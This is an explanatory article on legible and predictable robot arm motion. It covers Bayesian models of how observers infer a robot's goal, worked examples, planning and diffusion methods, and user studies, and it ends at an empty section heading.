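# Legible and predictable robot behavior: how robots can spare people the work of modeling them

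## What do "legible" and "predictable" mean, and what do they save a person from doing?

A robot's motion is legible if a person watching can tell early on what the robot's goal is. It is predictable if it follows the path that someone who already knew the goal would have guessed. Research on both properties belongs to the field of human-robot interaction and draws on an account from developmental psychology of how people interpret movement. The practical aim is to help people coordinate with robots, because a person working beside a robot has to fit their own actions to the robot's, usually without knowing how its software picks a path.

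Suppose a robot arm is reaching for one of two cups on a counter, and a person has to fetch the tea ingredients that go with that cup. Until the person knows which cup the arm is heading for, they can only wait or guess. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) built a laboratory task around this situation to compare three kinds of robot motion.

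Functional motion only has to reach the goal and avoid collisions. For arms with many joints, planners commonly find such motion by random sampling, growing a tree of collision-free arm positions from the start until a branch connects to the goal. The resulting path can twist about, and when there are two cups on a table, the arm can look until the very end as if it were going for the wrong one. This does no harm when the robot works alone. Predictable motion is functional motion that also matches what a person who knows the goal would expect, such as a direct reach for the cup. Legible motion is functional motion that lets a person who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. If the goal is the right-hand cup, the arm swings out to the right early, further than it needs to.

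### Two inferences in opposite directions

The person in these definitions is an observer, who makes two different inferences. The psychologists Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, illustrate them with the example of making coffee. An observer who sees someone load coffee into a machine infers from this action that the goal is a cup of coffee. If the observer already knows that the person wants coffee, they can instead infer actions from the goal, and expect the person to get water from the tap and heat it.

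*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) applies both ideas to robot arms, treating the arm's path as the action and the object at the end of it as the goal. Legibility depends on how well an observer can infer the goal from the first part of the path. The less of the path they need to see, the more legible it is. Predictability depends on the opposite inference, from goal to action. The observer pictures a whole path before the arm moves, and the closer the real path comes to that picture, the more predictable it is.

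Their comparison with handwriting illustrates the difference between legible and predictable. People make some effort to write legibly when somebody else has to read the result. In a diary they use their usual scrawl, which is predictable because a friend who opened the diary would expect it, though it may be hard to read.

### When the two agree and when they conflict

If the cups stand far apart, the same motion is both predictable and legible. Someone who knows the robot's goal is the right-hand cup expects a direct reach, and that reach also reveals the goal to someone who doesn't know it, because it would be an odd way to start toward the left-hand cup. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) describes the same effect in a corridor, where the efficient path toward one end is incompatible with going to the other, so the predictable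 motion is also the most legible one.

When the cups are closer together, the direct reach to the right-hand cup looks almost the same, for most of its length, as the direct reach to its neighbor. It is still predictable, but someone waiting to fetch ingredients learns very little from it. Swinging wide to the right shows the goal sooner, but the path is longer, and an observer who knew the goal would not have expected it. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues included both situations in their tea task. For the first order, the cups were far enough apart for a direct reach to convey the goal early. For the third, they were closer together and further from the robot.

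The arrangement of the goals matters as well as the distance between them. With three goals in a row, Dragan and Srinivasa found that the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path, because any exaggeration would point toward one of the others. Legibility and predictability can conflict because a predictable path has to fit its goal better than other paths to that goal, while a legible path has to make its goal more probable than the other goals. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, describes this as a mismatch between two spaces, since a robot conveying a goal searches over motions while the observer assigns probabilities to goals. The motion that best fits a goal may therefore convey it poorly. Even when the goal is clear, the rest of the motion may not be predictable. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that an arm can make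 its target obvious and still jitter or replan abruptly on the way.

Roboticists were slow to distinguish legibility from predictability. Papers from 2006 onward called robots "legible" if people could recognize or understand their intentions, and a 2011 paper by Takayama and colleagues used "readable" in much the same way. Much of this work assumed that if a robot moves as people expect, its intentions will be clear, so one way to make motion legible was to teach the robot expected motion from human demonstrations. Other groups kept the robot where the person could see it, or borrowed techniques from film animation such as anticipation, a visible preparation for the main movement. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa argued that the two properties are different and often contradictory, and defined each mathematically. Their definitions are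 still standard in papers from 2025 and 2026.

### The principle of rational action

Both inferences require some assumption about how agents behave. There are countless ways to make coffee, so knowing that someone wants coffee isn't enough to predict what they will do. And a person who pours water from a bottle into a cup might want to fill the cup, empty the bottle or cool the cup down, and the pouring alone doesn't show which.

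Dragan and Srinivasa adopted the principle of rational action, which Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, state as the assumption that actions serve to bring about goals by the most efficient means available. An observer can use this principle to predict an action from a known goal, by asking which action would reach the goal most efficiently in the situation, or to infer a goal from an observed action, by asking what end the action would be an efficient way of reaching.

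Most of the evidence that people expect agents to move efficiently comes from infants. In the classic test, an agent jumps on its way to an object. The jump is sensible if a barrier blocks the path, but without the barrier it would be more efficient to go straight ahead. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, used infants' looking behavior to study this expectation and concluded that one-year-olds can identify an agent's goal and judge whether its movement is a rational way to reach it. Liu and Spelke (2017) found the expectation at six months, in three experiments with 60 infants in total. The infants expected the most efficient path even from agents that had moved inefficiently before, so the expectation looks more like a default than like something learned about each agent. In a 2025 experiment in *Young Children's Understanding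 of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, 24 one-year-olds also seemed to expect efficiency, looking longer at a needless detour than at a direct approach. The Bayes factor was about 324, meaning the data were about 324 times as probable if inefficiency draws longer looks than if it does not. The samples are small, and infants watching a display differ from adults in everyday situations, but several studies have found the same result.

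This principle is useful for robotics because judging an action's efficiency takes only some knowledge of the surroundings and a rough idea of what the agent can do. Csibra and Gergely compare it with two other ways of reading an action. An onlooker can recall what followed similar movements in the past, but this doesn't help when the movement is new. Or the onlooker can imagine making the movement, but this assumes that the agent has a body and habits like the onlooker's. Both methods work poorly for an unfamiliar robot arm. *Teleological understanding of actions*, a later chapter by Csibra and Gergely, lists studies in which infants attributed goals to humanoid robots, boxes, balls and animated shapes.

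Reading an action also does not require a theory of the agent's mind. The observer relates the action to a goal and the obstacles in the way, all of which are things in the world. Csibra and Gergely think that even adults normally predict actions this way, and consider beliefs and desires only when they suspect that the agent has the facts wrong. This claim about adults is more a proposal than a finding, but if it is right, a person can read a robot's reach without knowing or imagining what goes on inside the robot.

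"Efficient" is broader than "short", though. Infants also treat actions with fewer steps as more efficient, and may accept a longer detour if the short way means squeezing through a narrow gap. When they do not yet know what a body can do, they sometimes expect a person to perform an impossible action because it looks efficient. An adult who has never seen a particular robot move may well be in a similar position.

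### Putting the expectation into a formula

To plan around an observer's expectations, a robot needs to represent them numerically. It first needs a cost function, which assigns each path or plan a number for how inefficient it is. The simplest cost function is the path's length. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, consider this reasonable for motion, where people presumably expect shorter paths, but much less safe for tasks with many separate steps, where expectations vary widely from person to person.

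An observer who expects the cheapest path will not be dumbfounded by one that is slightly longer. So the usual model has the observer expect a noisily rational agent, one that chooses cheaper behavior more often but not always:

P(behavior) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

P(behavior) is the probability that the observer gives to a particular path or plan, and cost is that path's cost. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values still need scaling to make the probabilities of all the options add up to one. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets, so probability falls exponentially as cost rises. The rationality coefficient β (beta) sets how steeply it falls. In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018) explain that as β grows very large, the observer expects only the best plan, and as β approaches zero, the observer treats every plan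 as equally likely. If a detour costs one unit more than the direct path, the direct path is about 2.7 times as probable as the detour when β is 1, and about 148 times as probable when β is 5.

This gives the inference from goal to action. Bayes' rule turns it around:

P(G | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | G) × P(G)

Here G is one of the candidate goals, those the observer considers possible, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the motion seen so far. The bar means "given". P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was before the robot moved, and P(ξ | G) is how likely this motion would be if G were the goal, which follows from the noisily rational model. P(G | ξ) is the observer's belief in the goal after watching. In cognitive science, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had already modeled how people interpret one another's actions in this way, as planning in reverse, from actions to goals (*Action understanding as inverse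 planning*, 2009).

Invented numbers can show how predictability and legibility conflict. Suppose that both cups are equally likely at first, and that the start of a direct reach has a probability of 0.5 if the goal is the right-hand cup. If the cups are far apart, the same start might have a probability of 0.05 if the goal is the left-hand cup. The observer's belief in the right-hand cup is then 0.5 / 0.55, or about 91%. If the cups are close together, the probability for the left-hand cup might be 0.45, and the belief drops to 53%. A wide swing to the right is less predictable for either cup, with a probability of, say, 0.2 for the right and 0.04 for the left, but it is more legible because it raises the belief to 83%.

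The noisily rational model has a known weakness, which *LESS is More* (2020) illustrates with a person walking around an obstacle. With one path on the left and one equally good path on the right, the model gives each side a probability of one half. Adding two more equally good paths on the right lowers the probability of going left to a quarter, although nothing about the choice between left and right has changed. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) argues that the mismatch between the model and real human behavior holds back human-robot interaction. Both papers use the model to predict what people will do. Work on legible motion uses it to represent what people expect a robot to do, so the same flaw would lead the robot to misjudge how surprising a path looks.

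### Who has to model whom

In one-sided modeling, the robot reasons about the person's inferences so that the person doesn't have to reason about the robot's reasoning. The robot has an observer model, which represents how the person will interpret its behavior, including which goals they consider possible and what they expect the robot to minimize. Its planner then looks for a path that the person would ordinarily interpret correctly. The person can interpret the robot's motion as they would that of almost anything else moving toward something.

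At the tea counter, the person who sees the arm swing right can infer that it is reaching for the right-hand cup, because swinging right is a bad way to reach the left-hand one. They do not have to know how the planner works, which way the elbow bends, or even that the robot chose the path for their benefit. They do still have to watch the arm, know which cups it might be reaching for, and draw the conclusion.

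If both sides modeled each other, the person would ask why the arm was swinging so wide and might decide that the robot was doing it to be understood. The robot would then have to account for that interpretation, and the person would have to account for the robot doing so. People seem to do some of this with one another. Adults exaggerate their movements to help a partner predict them, and *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (2025) cites evidence that one-year-olds stop expecting efficient actions when they watch two agents coordinating. A person who regards the robot as a partner may therefore read the swing as a signal rather than a plain reach, but experiments are needed to show how far people reason about a robot's intentions.

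The default reading also has a limit that no choice of path removes, because observers judge efficiency by the world as they see it. If the robot's camera has missed an obstacle, the arm may reach straight into it. *Perceptual teleology* (2018) describes the human version of this case, in which someone reaches straight for an object despite something in the way, and this can prompt the thought that they have not seen the obstacle. A person watching the robot must then go back to working out what it knows.

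## How does a robot compute motion that reveals its goal?

The two-cup example used invented probabilities, but a robot planning legible motion has to calculate them at every moment along each path it considers. Dragan and Srinivasa worked out how to do this in 2013 and 2014, and their formulas still appear, with small changes, in papers from 2026.

### The probability of each goal partway through a movement

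Suppose a robot's hand has moved from its starting point S to a point Q, and the observer has seen the motion ξ between them. To apply Bayes' rule, the robot needs P(ξ | G), the probability that its movement would have begun this way if G were its goal.

Dragan and Srinivasa consider every path the robot could have taken from S to G, including the silly ones. Each path gets a weight of exp(−cost), which is the noisily rational model with β set to 1. P(ξ | G) is then the share of the total weight that belongs to paths beginning with ξ:

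P(ξ | G) = (weight of all paths from S to G that begin with ξ) / (weight of all paths from S to G)

If many of the efficient ways to reach the right-hand cup begin with ξ, and few of the efficient ways to reach the left-hand cup do, then ξ is evidence that the robot is reaching for the right-hand cup.

Dragan (2015) justifies the exponential using the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose the robot knows only the average cost of the paths the observer expects. Many probability distributions fit that one fact. The principle is to choose the distribution that requires the fewest further assumptions, which is the exponential one.

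### Making the calculation feasible

Infinitely many paths lead from S to G, so the robot can't add up their weights one at a time. For movement across a floor, it can use an exact method called soft-maximum value iteration, which divides the space into cells and works backward from the goal. Ziebart and colleagues had used this method to predict where pedestrians were going. But each joint of an arm adds a dimension to the space. With 100 positions along each dimension, a floor has 10,000 cells and an arm with seven joints has 100 trillion.

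A robot can estimate the total weight of all the paths with Laplace's method, which uses the lowest-cost path and how the cost changes near it. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) describe this shortcut in *Assistive Teleoperation*. They found it while working on the reverse problem, in which a robot guesses what the person steering it wants to pick up.

Dragan sets out the steps. Call the cheapest path ξ*. Because its cost is a minimum, small changes to the path raise the cost only slowly at first, as if ξ* lay at the bottom of a bowl. A quadratic formula describes the bowl:

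C(ξ) ≈ C(ξ*) + ½ (ξ − ξ*)ᵀ H (ξ − ξ*)

C is the cost function, and H, the Hessian matrix, describes how steeply the bowl rises in each direction. The weight exp(−C) then forms a bell curve around ξ*. The total under a bell curve has a known formula, so the total weight of all the paths is roughly exp(−C(ξ*)) times a factor that depends only on H. If the cost really is quadratic, H is the same for every goal, and the factor cancels when the robot compares goals. This leaves the goal-probability formula:

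P(G | ξ) ∝ exp(−[C(ξ) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)]) × P(G)

C(ξ) is the cost of the path so far, V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of reaching G from Q, and V_G(S) is the lowest possible cost of reaching G from the start, S. The square brackets contain the extra cost of going through Q instead of directly to G, assuming the robot takes the best path from Q onward. The larger this extra cost is for a goal, the less probable that goal is.

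Dragan and Srinivasa usually define the cost as half the squared speed, added up over the whole movement. This cost is quadratic, and the lowest-cost movement is a straight line at constant speed. Path length is not quadratic, so the formula is only an approximation when length is the cost. Length is easier to check by hand, though, and *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) also uses it as the cost in the formula.

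### A worked example

In this example, the robot starts at (0, 0), its true goal is at (1, 4) and another goal is at (−1, 4). The observer at first thinks both goals are equally likely. Each goal is √17, or about 4.12, from the start in a straight line. The three paths compared below pass through different points halfway up.

The direct path to the true goal passes through (0.5, 2) and adds no distance if the robot is heading there. If the robot were heading to the other goal, it would have traveled 2.06 with 2.50 left to go, a total of 4.56, which is 0.44 longer than the direct path to that goal. The weights are exp(0) = 1 and exp(−0.44) = 0.645, so the true goal's probability is 1 / 1.645, or about 61%.

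A path that swings to the right through (1.5, 2) has covered 2.50 by that point. Finishing at the true goal takes another 2.06, for a waste of 0.44. Finishing at the other goal takes another 3.20, for a waste of 1.58. The weights are 0.645 and 0.206, so the probability of the true goal is 0.645 / 0.851, or about 76%.

The same steps for a very wide swing through (3, 2) give about 84%.

| Halfway point | Length so far | Left to true goal | Left to other goal | Extra length | Probability of true goal |
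|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | 2.06 | 2.06 | 2.50 | 0% | 61% |
| (1.5, 2) | 2.50 | 2.06 | 3.20 | 11% | 76% |
| (3, 2) | 3.61 | 2.83 | 4.47 | 56% | 84% |

Making the path 11% longer raises the probability by 15 percentage points, but making it 56% longer adds only 8 more. The probability also can never exceed 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88%, because the goals are 2 units apart and the other goal can therefore never be more than 2 units further from the hand than the true one. In this example, the probability is still 88% when the hand arrives at the goal.

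That last figure is too low for a real observer because β was set to 1. With β at 3, the direct path would already give 79% at the halfway point, and the ceiling would be 99.8%. How much a swing helps therefore depends on how strictly the observer expects the robot to be efficient, which the robot has to guess.

### Why the robot exaggerates

The swing to the right doesn't count against the true goal, even though it is an inefficient way to get there. The length already covered is the same whichever goal the robot has, so it cancels out of the comparison. In the example, the comparison depends only on how much further the hand now is from the other goal than from the true one. At the halfway point, that difference is 0.44 on the direct path, 1.14 with the moderate swing and 1.64 with the wide one.

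So a planner that looks for high probabilities will move the path away from the other goal even though no rule requires it. This exaggeration is one of the classic principles of film animation, and Dragan and Srinivasa note that they never defined it for the robot or gave the robot a reason to use it. When Dragan applied the same calculation to the robot's hand, the robot opened it wider than necessary before grasping the larger of two objects and closed it more than necessary before grasping the smaller one.

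Because of the cancellation, the model's observer only compares the two goals, however absurd the detour, and never considers that the robot might be broken or doing something else. With path length as the cost, the diminishing return gives the robot little reason to go to extremes. With squared distances, the difference between the goals grows without limit. At a point x units to the right of the center line, the squared distance to the other goal exceeds the squared distance to the true one by 4x. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa show that with their squared-speed cost the planner always gains by moving the path further out, so they cap the path's cost, a limit they call a trust region.

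### Scoring a whole path and improving it

The probability at one point isn't enough to judge a path, because a legible path should make the goal clear early and keep it clear. Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score is the probability of the true goal, averaged over the whole movement, with more weight on early moments:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

G* is the true goal, and the integral sign ∫ means adding up over time. The weight f(t) is often T − t, where T is the movement's duration, so the weight shrinks steadily to zero.

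A rough score for each of the three example paths is the weighted average of the probabilities at five evenly spaced moments, with weights of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. This assumes the hand moves in a straight line to the halfway point and then in another to the goal, taking the same time for each. On the path through (1.5, 2), the probabilities are 50%, 61%, 76%, 81% and 88%, so the score is (4 × 50 + 3 × 61 + 2 × 76 + 1 × 81 + 0 × 88) / 10, or about 62%. The direct path scores 56% and the very wide one 66%. These differences are smaller than at the halfway point because every path starts at 50%, and the start has the most weight.

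To find a path with a high score, the robot uses gradient ascent, a search that improves a path in small steps. It stores the path as a list of waypoints and begins with the efficient path, the one the observer would expect. For each waypoint it calculates the gradient, which is the direction of movement that would raise the score fastest. Then it shifts the whole path a little and repeats the calculation:

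new path = old path + (1/η) M⁻¹ ∇Legibility

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, and a larger η (eta) means smaller steps. The matrix M spreads each waypoint's shift along the rest of the path, so the path bends smoothly instead of forming a spike.

At each waypoint, the gradient points in the direction in which the cost of finishing at the other goal rises fastest relative to the cost of finishing at the true one. With the squared-speed cost, this direction is the same at every waypoint. It is parallel to the line from the other goal to the true one, which is directly to the right in the worked example. Because the start and the goal stay fixed, the path bulges outward between them, a little more with each gradient step.

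### How the scene changes the path

A robot has more difficulty revealing its goal when the possible goals are closer together. If they are at (0.5, 4) and (−0.5, 4), half as far apart as before, the probability of the true goal is only 53% halfway along the direct path. Swinging out through (1.5, 2) now makes the path 17% longer and raises the probability only to 64%. In Dragan and Srinivasa's simulations, the planner exaggerated its motion more when the goals were closer together.

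Halving every distance in the original example has a similar effect, lowering the probability of the true goal at the midpoint of the direct path from 61% to 55%. Over a short reach, heading for the wrong goal first wastes little motion, so the first part of the movement gives less evidence of the goal.

The formula also confirms that the direct path is best for the middle goal of three. If the true goal is a third one added at (0, 4), between the original two, the formula gives it a probability of 36% when the hand has moved straight up to (0, 2), barely better than a guess among three. If the hand has moved to (0.5, 2) instead, the middle goal's probability falls to 35% and the right-hand goal becomes the most probable. At (1.5, 2), the middle goal's probability is 30%.

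Most people would expect a robot to keep its distance from obstacles, so obstacles change the path an observer expects. Dragan and Srinivasa tried a cost function that penalizes both speed and closeness to obstacles. The legible path still went much closer to the obstacle than the observer would expect, because that side revealed the goal. Obstacles can also make a robot's path misleading when its planner doesn't account for an observer. In *Legibot* (2024), for example, a mobile robot's ordinary planner takes it around the right side of some obstacles, where it happens to line up with the wrong goal.

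A time weighting that favors the first moments makes the robot exaggerate its path sooner, while a flatter one allows the exaggeration to come later. There is no standard weighting. *Legibot* describes a version with a weight of 1/t, which falls steeply at first and then levels off. The hallway controller in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* uses a weight that falls in a straight line, and includes legibility as one term in the function it minimizes while steering. Nobody seems to have derived the weighting from how quickly people need to know the goal.

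### Local optima and expensive completions

Gradient ascent improves a path through small changes, so it can stop at a local optimum, a path that no small change improves even though a very different path would score higher. Dragan and Srinivasa found that different starting paths often led to different final ones when the cost function included obstacles. Even with the simple squared-speed cost, they could not rule out local optima. The efficient path is a sensible default starting point, but the search may still end at a poor path.

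Random search is one way around this. STOMP, a planning method from 2011, makes many randomly altered copies of the current path, scores them, and moves the path toward the better copies. It needs no gradient, and *PISTO* (2026) explains that averaging over random copies smooths out the small dips where a gradient method gets stuck. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) uses STOMP to plan motion that is legible to some observers and illegible to others.

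The completion costs are harder to compute. The robot needs V_G for every goal, at every waypoint, each time it adjusts the path. With the squared-speed cost and no obstacles, a short formula gives V_G, and Dragan and Srinivasa could optimize the motion of a whole arm in real time. With obstacles, finding each lowest-cost completion is a separate motion-planning problem. A path with 100 waypoints, two goals and 1,000 adjustments would require solving 200,000 of these problems.

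Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a rough approximation of the completion cost may work, because it only has to be accurate enough to produce a legible path. A planner might ignore some parts of the cost function or track only the hand instead of every joint, though they left this as a proposal.

### Generating legible motion from examples

Later researchers have tried to avoid writing cost functions by hand. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a shift from hand-designed costs to methods that learn from data, and then to diffusion models. (Some groups also learn the observer model itself from people's guesses.)

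A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into something resembling its training examples. During training, software adds noise to recorded robot motions and the network learns to estimate the added noise. To produce a new motion, the network starts with noise and subtracts its estimate in many small steps. If it also receives the goal, it produces a motion toward that goal.

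*Legibility Diffuser* (Bronars, Cheng and Xu, 2024) used such a model to generate legible motion without a cost function. At each step, the network estimates the noise once for the true goal and once for the other goal. The software then strengthens the first estimate and subtracts part of the second, which pushes the motion toward whatever distinguishes the two goals in the training examples. This push has to fade as the arm moves, because when it stayed strong throughout, it often drove the arm into positions unlike any in the examples, and the arm could not recover.

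In the main test of Legibility Diffuser, an arm reached for one of two blocks. Each motion's score measured how far the arm stayed from the wrong block, with distance early in the motion counting most. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores in the training examples, Legibility Diffuser averaged 1.14 in simulation, compared with 0.77 for an ordinary diffusion model and 0.45 for the average training example. On a real arm, Legibility Diffuser scored 0.68 and the ordinary model 0.42, and both reached the correct block 97% of the time.

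The method did much worse on a simulated kitchen task, where the legible choice was to handle a revealing object first. It could only select the most legible behavior in its examples, and in the hardest version of the task the human demonstrators had always handled that object late. The method scored 0.26 there, no better than the average demonstration, while a robot that went directly to the revealing object scored 0.73.

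Legibility Diffuser is designed to produce the most legible motion every time, which isn't always desirable. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) built Legibility Modulator, a motion generator whose expressiveness the user can set from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible).

To train it, Shi and colleagues needed examples of every degree of legibility. They generated smooth curves from the start to the goal and sorted them by where each one strayed furthest from the straight line, so as to cover many different shapes. Then they scored each curve with a simplified observer model that uses only the hand's current position, not its speed or the path it has taken so far. The model centers a bell curve on each goal, so a goal becomes more probable the closer the hand is to it compared with the other goal. For two goals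 equally far from the start, this is much the same as Dragan and Srinivasa's comparison with squared distances. The score again gives early points more weight.

Finally, they ranked the curves for each set of goals and converted the ranks to the scale from −1 to 1. A setting of 0 gives the middle-ranked curve. They describe it as the most predictable motion, but the ranking doesn't establish this because the score doesn't measure a curve's length or efficiency.

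The generator uses two diffusion models. The first takes the start, the goal, a map of the goal probabilities and the chosen setting, and produces a rough path of a few waypoints. The second turns this path into the actions that move the robot. Legibility depends on the shape of the whole path, so it makes sense to settle that shape before planning individual movements.

Shi and colleagues tested the system on the two-block task, once with a point moving on a plane and once with a simulated arm. With the setting at 1, they compared the system with an ordinary diffusion model, the competing method and the most legible training examples. The table gives the distance-based scores, where higher is better.

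| Method | Plane, red block | Plane, other block | Arm, red block | Arm, other block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion model | 1.54 | 1.23 | 3.05 | 3.24 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 1.97 | 1.67 | 3.85 | 3.95 |
| Legibility Modulator | 1.96 | 1.65 | 3.88 | 3.95 |
| Most legible examples | 2.02 | 1.69 | 3.94 | 3.74 |

Legibility Modulator matched Legibility Diffuser, and every method always reached the correct block. Legibility Modulator's advantage is its adjustable setting. As Shi and colleagues raised this setting from −1 to 1, the paths changed smoothly from ambiguous to exaggerated, and the score from the simplified observer model improved at every step.

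This is good evidence that the generator follows its setting, but weaker evidence that the setting corresponds to what people see. Shi and colleagues ran everything in simulation, without human participants, and measured the result with the same observer model they had used to label the training examples. Both of their scores also keep improving as the arm moves further from the wrong block, so neither would drop if the arm swung wide enough to confuse someone. The motion stays reasonable because the generator tends to stay close to the training curves.

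Someone still has to choose the setting, though Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) automated a simpler version of this choice, between legible and efficient motion, in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*. They call a scene ambiguous if, on the efficient path, the true goal's probability does not exceed another goal's by a chosen margin. In the worked example, the gap is 22 percentage points at the halfway point, so the scene would be ambiguous with a margin of 30. To save time, their software draws an ellipse that extends from the robot toward the goal and checks whether another goal lies inside, instead of calculating the probabilities.

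The system uses two small networks to steer a trained diffusion model, which is itself left unchanged. One network was trained on the most legible fifth of the examples and the other on the most efficient fifth. When the blocks were close together, the system kept further from the wrong block than the ordinary model, scoring 0.70 against 0.52. The researchers' own reconstruction of Legibility Diffuser scored 0.89, but its efficiency was only 0.13, compared with 0.43 for the new system. When the blocks were far apart, the new system's paths were more efficient than those of the other two.

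Jacquet Crétides and colleagues also ran the system on a real arm, where it took about five seconds to generate a motion, almost all of it spent running the original diffusion model. A person waiting to see which block the arm will choose would notice that delay, and a quicker start might help them more than a clearer path. The published tests of these three diffusion systems did not include human observers, and all three groups name user studies as future work.

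## Do people infer the goal sooner, and do they work better for it?

A legibility score predicts what people watching a robot will believe, so researchers have to test it on people. The first large test was an online video study from 2013, which Dragan and Srinivasa describe in their 2014 article. The tea experiment followed in 2015, and in it people also had to act on what they inferred. People inferred the goal sooner from legible motion in both studies. The evidence that they also finished their work sooner is much weaker. In later experiments, exaggerated motion did not help in some scenes or made people's guesses worse.

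### Guessing the goal from a video

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The videos showed a character reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The character was a dot moving on a plane, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human. Each character appeared in two videos, one of a path that the researchers' model scored as more predictable and one of a path that it scored as more legible. The researchers slowed the videos down and kept HERB's elbow and finger movements the same in both. They also cropped out the human's head so that viewers couldn't guess the target from the human's gaze.

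To measure predictability, the researchers showed people the starting position and the goal and asked them to imagine and draw the path they expected. These people then watched both videos of one character and rated from 1 to 7 how well each path matched what they had imagined. To measure legibility, they told other people to stop the video as soon as they knew which object the character was reaching for. Each of them saw only one video, because the target was always the same.

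The predictable paths matched expectations better, by an average of 0.8 points on the seven-point scale. Wrong guesses about the goal scored zero, and correct guesses scored more the earlier they came. Scores averaged 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable paths, while random guesses at random times would average 2.5. People could therefore infer a good deal about the goal even from a direct reach, and their scores were about a third further above chance when the path was legible.

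The p-value for the difference in goal guesses was 0.019, so a difference at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if the type of path had no effect. But both effects were small, with the type of path accounting for only about 2% of the variation in the ratings and in the guessing scores. Responses differed far more from person to person than between the two paths, so the averages are little help to a designer in predicting how a particular person will respond.

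Scoring every wrong guess as zero is also harsh, since anyone who keeps watching eventually sees which object the hand reaches. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore estimated the probability of a correct guess at each moment, assuming that everyone starts at 50% and ends at 100%. The estimated probability was higher for the legible paths throughout.

The advantage of legible motion was strong for the dot and HERB but weaker for the human. People who watched the human's exaggerated reach usually guessed correctly, but they waited longer to answer. The researchers suspect that people have firm expectations about how humans move, and lose confidence when a human moves even a little oddly.

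The predictability result did not hold for HERB. People found its direct reach no more expected than its exaggerated one. Some had drawn straight lines and others something closer to the legible path, and five more people asked what they expected each described a different motion. The result for the human is also uncertain. The article reports it as a success but prints a p-value of 0.28, which researchers would not normally accept as evidence. This may be a misprint for 0.028, since the article also prints a p-value of 0.45 that is far too large for the test statistic beside it. As printed, only the result for the dot clearly supports the claim that people expect the most efficient path.

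The model could predict which of HERB's paths was more legible even though it was wrong about which path people expected. This is possible because the observer only compares the goals, so an error about how HERB moves cancels out if it affects both reaches equally.

### Acting on the inference

For the tea experiment, Dragan and colleagues recruited 18 people from the local community, only five of whom had a technical background. In each round, participants filled four orders with the robot, putting the ingredients on the same tray as the cup. They knew the robot would take the two front cups before the two back ones, so they had to infer its goal only for the first and third orders. For the second and fourth, only one cup in the pair was left. The third order was the main test because its two possible cups were close together.

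Each person completed one round with each type of motion, in an order that varied from person to person. To avoid drawing attention to the motion, the researchers said they were testing three "programs". Coordination time ran from the start of the robot's motion until the person named the right cup aloud or began reaching for the right ingredients, whichever came first.

Legible motion cut coordination time by 33% compared with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 people were faster with it. Coordination took much longer with functional motion than with either of the others. For the first order, with the cups far apart, legible and predictable motion did equally well, as the theory implies.

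The researchers also measured total task time, which ended when the last ingredient touched the tray. It was somewhat shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). In the video recordings, some people who had inferred the cup early hesitated while collecting the ingredients and looked back at the robot to make sure. This checking used up part of the time they had gained, which may be one reason the difference was not larger.

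The evidence that legible motion reduces total time is stronger than the p-value implies. Of the 18 people, 15 were faster overall with legible motion, and a split that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time if the two motions were equally quick. Judging by its reported statistics, the published test treated the 54 measurements as if they came from 54 different people, which loses much of the benefit of comparing each person with themselves. The experiment therefore points to a small saving in the person's time.

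Even so, people would not have completed the order sooner by working faster. The robot's part of the task took longer than theirs, so the tray still had to wait for the cup. Inferring the goal earlier can shorten a joint task only if the person's part is what delays it.

### What people thought of the robot

At the end, the researchers asked people which program they had been fastest with, which was easiest and which they preferred. Legible motion did significantly better than predictable motion on these questions combined, and 12 of the 18 people preferred it. Ratings of fluency, trust, capability and similar qualities also tended to favor legible motion over predictable motion, but none of those differences was significant. Safety ratings were the same, so knowing where the arm was going evidently did not make people feel safer. Perhaps they already felt safe, since many worked comfortably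 next to the arm even when it moved erratically.

Functional motion received lower ratings than the other two on every scale. People mainly complained that they could not coordinate with it, and one participant called out "Wait for me!" while hurrying to catch up. Several people also read intentions into motion that came from random sampling, describing the robot as searching, playing on purpose or having tricked them. When a path did not fit any goal well, these people started to speculate about what was going on inside the robot.

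Two of the questions help show how much people reasoned about the robot's motives. People rated how easy it was to predict what the robot was reaching for at an average of 6.61 for legible motion and 6 for predictable motion. They rated the robot's ability to reason about how to make this easier for them at 5.27 and 5.11, respectively. They found the legible motion easier to interpret without crediting the robot with much more thought, which fits the idea of one-sided modeling. Some participants did notice the technique, though. One compared the start of the reach to pointing, and others said the wide movements made the cup easy to identify.

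### Why people called the exaggerated reach natural

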